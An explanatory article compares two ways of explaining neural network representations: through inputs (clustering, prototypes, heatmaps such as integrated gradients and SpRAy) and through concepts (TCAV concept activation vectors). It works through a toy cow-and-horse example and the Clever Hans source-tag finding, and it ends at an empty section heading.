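# Explaining neural network representations through inputs or through concepts

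## Inputs, activations and concepts: what is being compared

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output, such as a label or a predicted next word, through a long series of arithmetic steps. Training adjusts the network's weights, which can be billions of internal numbers, until the outputs fit the training examples. Engineers choose the shape of the network and the training procedure, but *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that they do not specify what the network learns. Interpretability is the field that tries to work out what a trained network has learned and why it behaves as it does.

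Some researchers explain a network by sorting and comparing its inputs, while others look inside it for higher-level properties, such as "striped" in a photograph or "binding site" in a protein. Much of their disagreement is about what makes two inputs alike, because two pictures that are close by one measure can be far apart by another.

### Layers, activations and representations

A network is a chain of functions, which Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, write as f = f⁽ᴸ⁾ ∘ … ∘ f⁽²⁾ ∘ f⁽¹⁾, where each f⁽ˡ⁾ is a layer. Each layer takes in a list of numbers and produces another list, which the next layer takes in. The list that a layer produces for one input is an activation, and each number in it comes from one unit, or neuron. A layer with 1,000 neurons turns each input, such as a photograph, into a point in a 1,000-dimensional space,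 called the layer's activation space.

Running N inputs through the network and stacking the activations of a layer with D neurons gives a table with N rows, one per input, and D columns. Klabunde and colleagues call this table the representation. Explanation depends on which inputs the layer places close together and which it places far apart. Rotating the whole activation space can change every entry in the table but preserves the distances between rows, so many researchers treat the original and rotated tables as equivalent. Stretching the space along one axis changes the distances, and so can change which inputs are neighbours.

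The arrangement also changes from layer to layer. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks using Unsupervised Clustering* (Liu and Arık, 2020) used a network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and grouped the pictures by their activations at four depths. At the earliest depth the groups followed colour and outline, so a cat and a frog with similar shapes and greyish-green tones shared a group. At the last depth the groups mostly followed the class labels but sometimes subdivided a class, as with one group that held only horses whose whole bodies faced the same way.

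### Where to measure likeness

A cluster is a group of points that are closer to one another than to the rest under a chosen measure of distance. Algorithms such as k-means, which groups points around a fixed number of centres, will find clusters in any list of points. The researcher has to choose which points to cluster.

The simplest way to compare inputs is by their raw coordinates, such as the pixels of an image, the words of a text or the letters of a protein sequence. This measures surface similarity, which is how alike the inputs are in raw form, regardless of what they mean or do.

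Comparing images by their raw pixels often works poorly, since shifting a photograph slightly to one side can change most of its pixel values. Researchers therefore often compare inputs by their embeddings, the vectors that a separate, already trained model assigns to them. That model's training determines which differences matter, so the resulting groups reflect its concepts, and the network under study may have learned none of them. Liu and Arık point out that some explanation methods measure similarity this way, using a network trained on a larger and possibly unrelated collection of images.

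The remaining choice is the studied network's own activations. Distances between activations depend on the network's weights, so a different network will generally give different distances.

### Four pictures and two networks

A small example shows how far these choices can diverge. Suppose that a picture consists of three numbers. The first two describe the background, with 9 for grass and 1 for beach, and the third describes the animal, with 1 for a cow and 0 for a horse. There are four pictures:

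- cow on grass: (9, 9, 1)
- horse on grass: (9, 9, 0)
- cow on beach: (1, 1, 1)
- horse on beach: (1, 1, 0)

The ordinary distance between two pictures is the square root of the summed squared differences. The cow on grass and the horse on grass differ only in the third number, so their distance is 1. The cow on grass and the cow on the beach are √(8² + 8²) ≈ 11.31 apart. Any sensible clustering of the raw coordinates into two groups separates the grass pictures from the beach pictures.

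A network we'll call the animal network has a one-neuron layer that computes 10 times the third value plus 0.1 times the first. Its activations are 10.9 for the cow on grass, 0.9 for the horse on grass, 10.1 for the cow on the beach and 0.1 for the horse on the beach. The two cows are 0.8 apart, and so are the two horses, while each cow is more than 9 away from each horse. A background network, whose layer outputs the first value unchanged, has activations of 9, 9, 1 and 1 for the same inputs in the same order.

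| Pair of pictures | Distance in raw coordinates | Distance in the animal network | Distance in the background network |
|---|---|---|---|
| cow on grass, horse on grass | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| cow on beach, horse on beach | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| cow on grass, cow on beach | 11.31 | 0.8 | 8 |
| horse on grass, horse on beach | 11.31 | 0.8 | 8 |
| cow on grass, horse on beach | 11.36 | 10.8 | 8 |
| horse on grass, cow on beach | 11.36 | 9.2 | 8 |

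The animal network groups the pictures by animal, and the background network groups them by scenery. If each network outputs "cow" when its activation exceeds 5 and "horse" otherwise, the animal network labels all four pictures correctly. The background network labels the cow on grass and the horse on the beach correctly but mislabels the other two.

An embedding borrowed from another network can mislead. With the same numbers, suppose a researcher studies the background network but sorts the pictures with the animal network's layer. The clusters are cows and horses, a distinction the background network does not make, since its activations for a cow and a horse on grass are identical.

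Real networks can behave much like the background network. If most cows in the training photographs stand on grass, a network can label cows fairly well by detecting grass, as *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) explains. The cow on the beach comes from *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018), which reports the results of giving photographs to a commercial image tagger. For a cow in a pasture, the tagger returned "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For cows on a beach, its top five labels included "water" and "beach" but no animal. Beery and colleagues also tested a classifier on pictures from automatic wildlife cameras at 20 places in the American Southwest. It mislabelled 19% of the animal pictures from places where it had trained and 41% of those from new places. Cropping each picture to a box around the animal cut the errors to 8% and 20%, but the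 error rate still more than doubled at new places. Some of the remaining gap may come from lighting and camera type, which also vary between places, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the background.

Tests that hide the object are more direct. In *Rethinking Global Average Pooling* (2026), the background still triggered some classes, including basketballs and bearskin hats, nearly 100% of the time when the object was covered. This happened in every network design tested. Players, courts and military uniforms seem to have been enough. *Understanding Contextual Bias in Agricultural CNNs Through Hidden-Neuron Concept Induction* (2026) cites a similar check on eight farm image datasets. In six of them, patches showing mostly background were enough to predict the label better than chance.

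### Why raw clusters alone describe no particular network

Clustering the raw coordinates uses only the inputs, not the network's weights, so it gives the same two clusters for the animal network, the background network and a network with random weights. The clusters therefore cannot describe any particular network. Changing the units so that the animal value ran from 0 to 100 would make the raw clusters separate cows from horses, but it would do so for every network. Clustering embeddings from another model has the same problem, because it does not use the studied network's weights either.

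Raw clusters carry information about a network only once we compare them with its outputs or internals. The animal network labels one picture "cow" and one "horse" in both the grass cluster and the beach cluster, so the clusters don't help predict its outputs. The background network labels every picture in the grass cluster "cow" and every picture in the beach cluster "horse". Given these outputs, "it sorts pictures by scenery" is a claim about the background network in particular, and it could have turned out false.

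In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested heatmaps, which highlight the pixels that supposedly matter most to a network's output. Some published heatmaps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that involves no trained network. Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer, and recomputed the maps. Maps built from plain gradients, which measure how strongly each pixel affects the output, changed, but those from Guided Backpropagation, a popular method, did not. An explanation in terms of pixels can therefore depend on the network it is about, and a researcher can check whether it does. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) applies the same standard to methods that describe a network's internal state in sentences, requiring that a check on an explanation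 be able to refute it.

Comparing outputs as well has limits. The probe dataset, the set of inputs a researcher runs through a network to study it, may be too narrow. If it contains only the cow on grass and the horse on the beach, the animal network and the background network give the same answers, and both layers keep the two pictures well apart. More generally, Barez and colleagues note that two models with identical input–output behaviour can carry out radically different computations. But Klabunde and colleagues argue that if two networks disagree in their outputs, their representations must differ at some layer, unless the final classification layer accounts for the whole disagreement.

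### Concepts, directions and regions

"Concept" is the least settled of the basic terms. Schwalbe (2022), in *Concept Embedding Analysis*, restricts it to notions that people can describe in natural language. Barez and colleagues use it for a reusable unit of information recognisable across contexts, whether or not humans have a word for it. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) defines a human concept as a set of inputs. By that definition, "cow" in the world of four pictures is the set containing the cow on grass and the cow on the beach.

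A set of examples is easy to work with, but it supplies only part of a concept's extension, the things that fall under the concept. In *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, Räz (2023) explains that philosophers distinguish this extension from the concept's meaning. If someone gathers cow pictures only from pastures, the collection fits "cow" and "grass" equally well, so it can't show which one a matching pattern in the activations stands for. Räz gives the example of a network that seems to have learned "airplane" but may be responding to a shiny tube with horizontal bars. Without settling these disputes, a concept can be defined as a property that many inputs can share and that researchers take some structure in the activations to stand for.

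Often that structure is a direction, a vector in activation space along which the concept should grow stronger. Multiplying the activation and the direction entry by entry and adding the products gives the strength. If a layer passes all three picture values on unchanged, the direction (0, 0, 1) gives 1 for both cows and 0 for both horses, so it separates the animals. Clustering the same activations separates grass from beach instead, because the background dominates the distances. A search for directions, including the large automated searches that use sparse autoencoders, can therefore find something that a search for clusters misses. Finding a direction does not show whether later layers use it.

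*In Search of Meaning*, by Bíla and Farkaš, compares human-defined concepts with clusters of activations in a small network trained on handwritten digits. At each layer, they trained some classifiers to recognise four such concepts and others to recognise clusters that an algorithm had found in the same activations. Cluster membership was easier to predict. They acknowledge that this is partly because the algorithm groups activations that lie close together, while the examples of one concept may be scattered through the space.

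A region is a bounded part of activation space, described by a centre and the variation around it. In the animal network, the cows at 10.9 and 10.1 form a region centred on 10.5, with grass 0.4 above the centre and beach 0.4 below. The horses form another region centred on 0.5, with the same offsets. The network encodes the animal in the centre and the background in the offset. In *From Directions to Regions*, Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026) fitted regions of this kind to two language models, using text from the same collection. In Gemma-2-2B, the regions mostly corresponded to particular words or word fragments. In Llama-3.1-8B, most covered broad themes, even with 32,000 regions. The two models arrange similar material differently, as the two toy networks do.

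### Faithfulness

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what the network does, as opposed to how plausible it looks. The distinction owes much to Jacovi and Goldberg (2020). In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, they warn that people cannot judge faithfulness by inspection, because anyone who already understood the network would not need the explanation. For example, "It outputs 'cow' when there is a cow" sounds right for the background network if the only picture shown is the cow on grass.

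One remedy comes from *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), which proposes judging an explanation by whether people who have read it can better predict the model's outputs on similar inputs. The cow explanation predicts "cow" for the cow on the beach, but the background network outputs "horse". The explanation matches the network on two of the four pictures. This rate of agreement, called fidelity, depends heavily on the probe dataset. On the cow on grass and the horse on the beach alone, the same wrong explanation scores 100%. Liu and Arık used fidelity to judge their clusters. A simple model given only the clusters each picture fell into reproduced 92% of the original network's predictions on CIFAR-10, but 61% on a harder dataset with 20 broad classes.

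Jacovi and Goldberg also found that many tests of faithfulness assume that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. They leave open whether this assumption is valid, and the two toy networks show how it can fail on a narrow set of inputs. Because every explanation simplifies, they recommend asking how faithful an explanation is, and for which inputs, rather than classifying it as faithful or unfaithful.

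### Four positions

Researchers who work from inputs hold that groups of inputs, single examples and highlighted pixels or words explain a network in terms people can inspect directly. Those who look for concepts hold that a network relies on properties shared by inputs that may look nothing alike. They look for these properties in directions in the network's activations. Shafran and colleagues, who group activations into regions, argue that a region's centre and the variation around it capture concepts that single directions break into pieces. Researchers at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research argue in *activation space interpretability may be doomed* that activations also contain structure from the data that the network never uses, so an explanation must also draw on the network's computation.

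## The case for explaining a network through its inputs

Explaining a network through its inputs uses things people can readily understand, such as photographs and sentences, rather than lists of 1,000 activation values. It also does not require researchers to assume that a concept corresponds to a direction, a region or any other structure inside the network. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) notes that computing a heatmap does not require understanding individual neurons. Claims about inputs are also easy to check. If someone claims that a network labels photographs by their scenery, anyone can edit the scenery and see whether the label changes.

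Researchers who look for concepts also depend on examples. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites activations as sums of a few vectors from a large learned dictionary. Each dictionary entry, or feature, starts as an unlabeled vector, and researchers usually work out its meaning from the inputs that activate it. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* drops the written description and counts a feature as interpretable if a person can tell the inputs that activate it from those that don't.

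### Grouping raw inputs with k-means

The k-means algorithm sorts inputs into k groups, where the researcher chooses k. Each group has a centre, μ, which is the average of its members. As Kauffmann, Esders and colleagues (2019) set out in *From Clustering to Cluster Explanations via Neural Networks*, the algorithm looks for the centres that minimise the total squared distance from each input x to its nearest centre:

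J = Σₙ minⱼ ‖xₙ − μⱼ‖²

The usual procedure, Lloyd's algorithm, starts from a guess at the centres. It assigns every input to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of the inputs assigned to it, and repeats these two steps until the assignments no longer change.

For the four pictures from the previous section, the algorithm starts with k = 2 and the two cows, (9, 9, 1) and (1, 1, 1), as centres. The horse on grass joins the cow on grass, and the horse on the beach joins the cow on the beach. The centres move to (9, 9, 0.5) and (1, 1, 0.5). The next round changes nothing, so the algorithm stops with J = 1.

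The algorithm gives a different answer if it starts with centres at (5, 5, 1) and (5, 5, 0). Each cow then has a squared distance of 32 from the first centre and 33 from the second, and the reverse is true for each horse. The algorithm stops at once with the cows in one group and the horses in the other, at J = 128. This is a local minimum, which is all the algorithm is guaranteed to reach, as *Statistical and Computational Guarantees of Lloyd's Algorithm and its Variants* (2016) notes. The paper adds that finding the best grouping is NP-hard, meaning that no known method does it efficiently in every case. Researchers usually run the algorithm from several starts and keep the result with the lowest J. Here they would keep the grouping by scenery and discard the grouping by animal, which matches the animal network.

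We can't use J to choose the number of groups, k, either, because the lowest possible J never rises as k grows and reaches zero when every input has its own group.

### Letting one member stand for a group

A grouping becomes an explanation of a network once someone uses it to predict the network's outputs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, describe the simplest way to do this. Pick a representative for each cluster, run only the representatives through the network, and assume that the network treats every other member of the cluster in the same way. If f is the network, c(x) is the cluster of input x, and r is the cluster's representative, the explanation predicts

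f̂(x) = f(r₍c(x)₎)

The prediction is constant within each cluster and can jump at the border between two clusters.

The centre is often a poor representative. In the grass cluster it is (9, 9, 0.5), which is half cow and half horse. Similarly, the average of a thousand photographs is a blur unlike anything in the training data. A common alternative is the medoid, the cluster member with the smallest total distance to the others.

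Fidelity is then the share of inputs for which f̂(x) equals f(x). With the two cows as representatives, the grass and beach clusters score 100% on the background network but only 50% on the animal network. Choosing other representatives doesn't raise the animal network's score, so measuring fidelity can reveal a bad explanation.

A high fidelity score can be misleading. With four clusters, the explanation would score 100% on both networks, but only by listing all of their answers. If a network outputs "healthy" for 95% of scans, an explanation with a single cluster would score 95%. Explanations should also be scored on new inputs. Liu and Arık clustered activations and predicted from the mix of labels in each cluster. Their method matched all of their network's predictions on the CIFAR-10 training pictures, but scored 92% on test pictures, the figure reported in the previous section.

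### Nearest examples and prototypes

A representative can also serve as a summary for people, and researchers then call it a prototype. A related method explains a single output by showing the training examples most similar to the input. If a network labels a scan "tumour", for example, a doctor could compare it with the three most similar scans in the training set. If similarity is measured on the raw inputs, both methods work even for people who can query the network but can't see its internals.

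The choice of measure matters a good deal. Liu and Arık showed 18 people a test photograph and 12 training photographs, three from each of four sources, and asked which training photograph was most similar to the test one. In 130 of 316 trials, people chose a picture from a method that combined several layers of the network. In only 56 did they choose one of the nearest neighbours in the layer just before the output. That layer mostly groups pictures by class, so its neighbours may be closer to the network's decision but less convincing to a person. The study measured agreement with human judgement, not faithfulness to the network.

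Prototypes have another weakness, which Kauffmann and colleagues point out: they do not reveal which of their features made them typical. The cow on grass could be the prototype of a cluster of cows, of grass, or of cows on grass. Their remedy is to rewrite the clustering itself as a small neural network and compute a heatmap for it. For a cluster with centre μ_c and one rival with centre μ_k, the network calculates

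h = w·x + b, where w = 2(μ_c − μ_k) and b = ‖μ_k‖² − ‖μ_c‖²

The result is positive exactly when x lies nearer to μ_c. With several rivals, the network takes the smallest h. The method gives each input value a share of h proportional to (xᵢ − mᵢ)wᵢ, where m is the midpoint between the centres.

For the grass and beach clusters, w is (16, 16, 0), b is −160 and m is (5, 5, 0.5). The cow on grass has h = 128, of which 64 is assigned to each background value and 0 to the animal value, so the picture is a prototype of grass. This explains the clustering, but the explanation still does not involve the network under study.

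### Heatmaps

The simplest heatmaps score each pixel or word by its gradient, which measures how much a very small change in it affects the output. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) shows that this can fail even for a function of one number, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU(z) equals z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. The output rises from 0 to 1 as x does, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so x gets a score of 0 even though the output depends only on x.

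Their method, integrated gradients, compares the input x with a neutral baseline x′, such as a black image. It moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input and accumulates the gradients on the way:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here F is the network's output and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In the one-number example with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so the score is 2 × ½ = 1. The scores always add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness. The method requires no change to the network, and Sundararajan and colleagues estimate that it takes between 20 and 300 network calls.

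For the picture of a cow on grass, with (0, 0, 0) as the baseline, the scores are (0.9, 0, 10) for the animal network's activation and (9, 0, 0) for the background network's. The heatmaps differ because each network's gradients come from its own weights.

The scores depend on the baseline. For the horse on grass, the animal network's scores are (0.9, 0, 0). The animal value scores 0 because it is 0 in both the picture and the baseline, yet that 0 is the reason the network outputs "horse". With the cow on grass as the baseline, the scores become (0, 0, −10). In photographs, black pixels always score 0 against a black baseline because they match it.

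The path from baseline to input is also a choice. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) replaces the straight line with another route, which preserves completeness but may give different scores to two inputs that play identical roles. Sundararajan and colleagues proved that, among methods that follow a single path, only the straight line always gives such inputs equal scores. But *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cautions that such proofs assume a particular class of methods from the start. Averaging over many paths, for instance, can satisfy the same conditions with different results. For a function that returns the smaller of two numbers, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first number. The Shapley–Shubik method switches the numbers from baseline to input one at a time, averages over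 both orders, and gives each number half. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference between these answers somewhat subjective.

Experiments do not easily settle such questions. If altering the highest-scoring pixels lowers the output, the reason may only be that the altered picture looks like nothing in the training data. Sundararajan and colleagues could find no test that separated a fault in the network from a fault in the heatmap method, so they argued from axioms instead.

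### Grouping heatmaps instead of images

Each heatmap explains one output, and nobody can carefully inspect ten thousand of them. Lapuschkin and colleagues proposed spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which clusters the heatmaps. They named the problem they were looking for after Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its trainer's reactions.

They compared two image classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs with 20 classes of object. One was a neural network already trained on a much larger collection. The other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that applies a linear rule to statistics of small image patches. The two were almost equally good on horses, with average precision (a standard score for ranking pictures of a class above the rest) of 81.6% for the neural network and 80.5% for the Fisher vector classifier.

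SpRAy works in four steps:

1. Compute a heatmap for every picture of a class. Lapuschkin and colleagues used layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts from the output score and divides it backwards through the layers. Each neuron passes its share to the neurons that feed it, in proportion to their contributions, until the shares reach the pixels.
2. Shrink the heatmaps to a common size, here 20 by 20.
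3. Link each heatmap to its nearest neighbours, and put the links in a matrix W, with 1 for a link and 0 for none. Then calculate L = D − W, where D is a diagonal matrix that holds the number of links for each heatmap.
4. Calculate the eigenvalues of L, numbers that reveal how the web of links is divided. If it falls into four separate pieces, exactly four eigenvalues are zero. Real groups usually have a few links between them, so the researcher looks for several eigenvalues near zero followed by a jump, and then inspects the groups.

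The eigenvalues indicated that the horse photographs formed a single connected cluster, arranged by scene and colour. The neural network's heatmaps also formed one cluster, but the Fisher vector classifier's heatmaps split into four groups. In one group the scores fell on the horse and rider, and in another on the wooden hurdles at riding events. In the other two they fell on a photographer's source tag near the bottom of the picture, with portrait photographs in one group and landscape photographs in the other. About a fifth of the horse pictures carried such a tag, all of them from the same online archive. The collection had been a popular benchmark for years without anyone reporting the tags.

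Edits to the pictures confirmed the finding. When Lapuschkin and colleagues removed the tag from a horse picture, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car, the classifier's output changed from "car" to "horse". Removing the tag barely changed the neural network's output for the horse. These edits largely avoid the problem with altering pixels, since a photograph without a tag is still an ordinary photograph.

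The two classifiers had nearly equal scores on horses, but clustering their heatmaps separated the one that used the tag from the one that did not. Clustering the photographs could not have done this. Heatmaps can reveal such a difference only if the method that produces them responds to the model's weights, which Adebayo and colleagues test by randomising the weights.

People had already noticed the tag while inspecting heatmaps by hand, so SpRAy did not discover it. The stronger evidence comes from aeroplanes. Lapuschkin and colleagues had padded photographs into squares by repeating the pixels at the border, which in aeroplane photographs were usually plain blue sky. SpRAy's clusters revealed that the network was using this padding as a sign of an aeroplane, which a manual inspection of heatmaps for all 20 classes had missed. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output.

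Heatmaps also helped avoid a mistake that would have been easy to make from the outputs alone. Both classifiers seemed to do better on horse pictures with hurdles, which suggests that both used the hurdles. The heatmaps supported this for the Fisher vector classifier, but for the neural network they highlighted the horse, photographed from the front in mid-jump, and the rider's knees.

### Prediction without mechanism

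Ayonrinde and Jaburi assess the cluster explanation, whether it groups inputs or activations, against criteria from the philosophy of science. They write about mechanistic interpretability, which seeks causal accounts of what happens inside a network. They hold that a valid explanation in this field must be about the network itself, refer to real parts of it, make predictions that could fail, and trace an unbroken causal chain from the input to the behaviour. Among valid explanations, they prefer those that are simple, predict new observations, and are hard to vary, meaning that adjusting the details to fit awkward data would make the explanation worse.

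Clustering meets some of these criteria reasonably well. It compresses many inputs into a few groups, the number of groups controls how simple the explanation is, and anyone can test its predictions against the network. It fails on causation, because an input's cluster doesn't show which steps inside the network led to the output. Ayonrinde and Jaburi add that the explanation may predict new cases poorly if outliers distort the clusters.

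Ayonrinde and Jaburi give sparse autoencoders a better but still mixed rating. A sparse autoencoder describes part of the network, so it can contribute to a causal explanation without being one. Its predictions can be proved wrong, and researchers test it on new data. One dictionary also has to account for every activation in a layer, which ties many observations together. But some features help reconstruct the activations while barely affecting the network's output, so they are in effect free parameters. When the fit is poor, researchers can also enlarge the dictionary or let more features switch on at once. Counting the bits needed to describe each activation limits this growth somewhat. Ayonrinde and Jaburi still consider it an open question how to ensure that the features affect what the network does. So a critic who prefers sparse autoencoders to clustering can't claim that they already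 supply the missing mechanism.

The assessment does not cover heatmaps, but integrated gradients has the same limit by design. Sundararajan and colleagues require that two networks with the same output for every input receive the same heatmap, however different their internal steps. They see this as a merit, since internal details that never affect the output should not affect the credit, but it also means that the method cannot be used to distinguish the two mechanisms. Layer-wise relevance propagation does not meet this requirement, so its heatmaps can differ between two such networks, but a score for each pixel still does not describe the steps. The missing mechanism may not matter much to someone deciding whether to trust a horse classifier, because the tag explanation correctly predicted what would happen to a car with a tag on it.

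### Where and what

The main objection to heatmaps is that they show where the important pixels are but not what the network detects in them. A heatmap that highlights a horse's flank looks much the same whether the network is responding to the outline, the brown colour or the texture of the coat.

The problem remains when the heatmaps are clustered. SpRAy split the source tag across two clusters because the tag's position on the shrunken heatmap depended on the shape of the photograph. By the same logic, two different cues in the same place could end up in one cluster. Some cues, such as an object's overall size, have no particular location.

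A recent test supports this. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations*, Delzer and Bender (2026) trained classifiers on small datasets in which a misleading cue almost always accompanied the right answer. They used SpRAy to sort the pictures by whether the cue was present. SpRAy performed poorly when the cue was complex and when very few pictures lacked it. They deliberately chose hard conditions, but consider them realistic for medicine. They know of no broadly suitable alternative except labelling the pictures by hand.

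Defenders can reply that position is often enough. A reader can see that whatever a classifier finds in the bottom left corner isn't a horse, without knowing exactly what it is. Position is more informative when the inputs are aligned. *Identifying Alzheimer's Disease Prediction Strategies of Convolutional Neural Network Classifiers* (2025) applied SpRAy to brain scans after warping the heatmaps to a standard brain, so that each position corresponded to roughly the same anatomy in every patient. Position can also reveal a shortcut that a simple search for a concept misses. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) compares how different models spread their heatmap scores over regions of the image. In some cases, this comparison detected the shortcut even though deleting the single direction that was supposed to carry it hardly changed the predictions.

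When the location of the evidence isn't enough to explain an output, a counterfactual can show which feature mattered. A counterfactual is a version of the input with the smallest change that flips the network's output. If turning a brown horse grey changes the label, the network was using colour, which a heatmap of the flank could not have shown. Delzer and Bender also compared methods for repairing classifiers that rely on misleading cues. Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation, which adds counterfactuals to the training data, was the most consistently effective. It was also the only method they tested that did not need the pictures sorted by cue beforehand.

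Another reply is to split the heatmap into several. *Normalized Relevance Measure as a Unifying Framework* (2026) used k-means to group the activations at an early and a late stage of VGG16, an image classifier. It then drew a separate heatmap for each of the most important combinations of an early and a late group. For a photograph of a goldfish, two of the top five maps centred on the background, which a single map would have merged with the fish. The extra detail comes from the network's activations, so this version of the method doesn't work from inputs alone.

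## The case for explaining a network through concepts

People usually explain a classification by naming properties. They might say an animal is a zebra because it has hooves and stripes. The word "striped" also applies to a tiger or a deckchair, even though images of them share hardly any pixels with an image of a zebra. Most things also have several properties at once, so one blurry photograph can show a striped object outdoors. Researchers who look for concepts think explanations of networks should work the same way, using a limited vocabulary of properties that different inputs can share and applying several of them to each input.

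Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, describe an interpretation as a function that maps a network's pixel values and activations to the concepts people think in. The function need not be perfect or cover every concept. They object that users of heatmaps must inspect them one by one and can't choose which concept to ask about. If the ears are brighter in one cat's heatmap than in another's, for example, it is hard to tell how much ears matter to the label "cat".

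### Concepts that people name in advance

Kim and colleagues define a concept by examples, so a doctor with no training in machine learning can add one by collecting pictures. For "striped", the procedure is:

1. Collect pictures of striped things, and a set of random pictures as counterexamples. Thirty pictures per concept were enough in some of their tests.
2. Run both sets through the network and record the activations at one layer.
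3. Train a linear classifier to tell the two sets of activations apart. It places a flat boundary through activation space.
4. Take the vector at right angles to the boundary, pointing towards the striped examples, and scale it to length 1.

The result, v, is the concept activation vector (CAV) for "striped". Computing it does not change the network, and the concept need not be one of the network's labels.

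The next step is to test whether the output depends on that direction. Write a(x) for the layer's activation on input x, and hₖ for the score that the rest of the network computes for class k. The sensitivity of the class to the concept is

S(x) = ∇hₖ(a(x)) · v

This is the rate at which the score for, say, "zebra" rises as the activation moves a tiny distance in the "striped" direction. Testing with CAVs (TCAV) summarises the result for a whole class. If Xₖ is the set of inputs with label k, then

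TCAV = |{x ∈ Xₖ : S(x) > 0}| / |Xₖ|

A score of 0.9 for "striped" and "zebra" means that moving towards "striped" would raise the zebra score for 90% of the zebra pictures.

The four pictures from the first section provide an example. Suppose a layer passes the three picture values on unchanged. For "grass", the examples are the two grass pictures and the counterexamples are the two beach pictures. A common shortcut for step 3 is to subtract the average of the counterexamples from the average of the examples, which gives (8, 8, 0), or about (0.71, 0.71, 0) after scaling. The animal network's cow score has a gradient of (0.1, 0, 10), so its sensitivity to grass is 0.07. The background network's gradient is (1, 0, 0), so its sensitivity is 0.71. Both sensitivities are positive for both cows, so both networks get a TCAV score of 1 for grass, although the background never changes the animal network's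 answer on these pictures. The score depends only on the signs of the sensitivities, but Kim and colleagues mention that a measure could include their sizes instead.

Because even two sets of random pictures will produce some vector, Kim and colleagues repeat the training, typically 500 times with new counterexamples, and keep a concept only if its scores differ significantly from 0.5. In two widely used image classifiers, the concepts that passed included red for fire engines and stripes for zebras. Other concepts pointed to biases in the training pictures. "Female" was highly relevant to the class "apron", and "arms" mattered more to "dumbbell" than the other concepts they tested, presumably because photographs of dumbbells often include someone lifting them.

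These results are plausible but not necessarily faithful. Kim and colleagues ran a better test on networks whose behaviour they could check by other means. They trained four networks on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions written across the bottom, and varied how often the captions were wrong. They then tested the networks on photographs without captions, where a network could recognise cabs only by using the picture. All four relied mainly on the picture for cabs, and the TCAV scores matched this result. For cucumbers, networks trained with less reliable captions relied more on the picture, and their TCAV scores for the picture were also higher.

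Fifty people then looked at heatmaps for two of these networks and rated the importance of the picture and the caption. They identified the more important one 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and they were about as likely to be very confident when wrong as when right. This is good evidence that a concept score can show which of two concepts is more important when a heatmap does not, at least where the two concepts are known in advance.

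Kim and colleagues also examined a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from 0 to 4. The network often graded mild cases (level 1) as level 2. At level 1, it was sensitive to a type of aneurysm that doctors associate more with level 2, which suggested a reason for the error. The doctor they consulted said she would like to tell the model to give these aneurysms less weight at level 1.

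### What a concept vector can pick up by accident

The person who collects the pictures names the concept vector, but the vector may also represent something else. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) call this entanglement in *Explaining Explainability*. Suppose that in the toy example the only grass picture shows a cow and the only counterexample shows a horse on a beach. The "grass" vector becomes (8, 8, 1) before scaling, and the animal network's sensitivity to it is 0.95 instead of 0.07, almost entirely because of the cow. In a skin cancer classifier, Nicolson and colleagues found concepts so entangled that the TCAV results were uninterpretable. Changing the counterexamples also substantially changed what a vector meant.

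A vector can also encode position. If every striped object in the examples is on the left, the vector may stand for "stripes on the left". Nicolson and colleagues train separate vectors for different positions to test whether a network responds to a concept in the same way wherever it appears.

They also show that adding the "striped" vector at an early layer generally cannot have the same effect on every input as adding the "striped" vector from a later layer. A TCAV score therefore describes one layer, and they recommend computing it at several. Kim and colleagues had already found that classifiers for colours were accurate throughout a network, while those for objects and people became more accurate in later layers.

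Another difficulty is that each random set of counterexamples gives a slightly different vector. In *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, Wenkmann and Garreau (2025) proved that under mild conditions the variance of the vector falls in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of random counterexamples. They found the same pattern in experiments with images, tables, text and combined image–text models.

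The TCAV score often does not settle down in the same way. In the background network, the true sensitivity to "cow" is exactly 0, so a tiny error in the "cow" vector can make the sensitivity positive for every picture or negative for every picture. The score therefore jumps between 1 and 0 however small the error becomes. Wenkmann and Garreau attribute the remaining variance in real networks largely to inputs whose sensitivity is close to 0. They recommend splitting the counterexamples into several sets and averaging the scores, because the variance of the average is inversely proportional to the number of runs. When the vector itself is needed, for example to push a model's activations, it is better to put all the counterexamples into one large set.

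### When one direction is not enough

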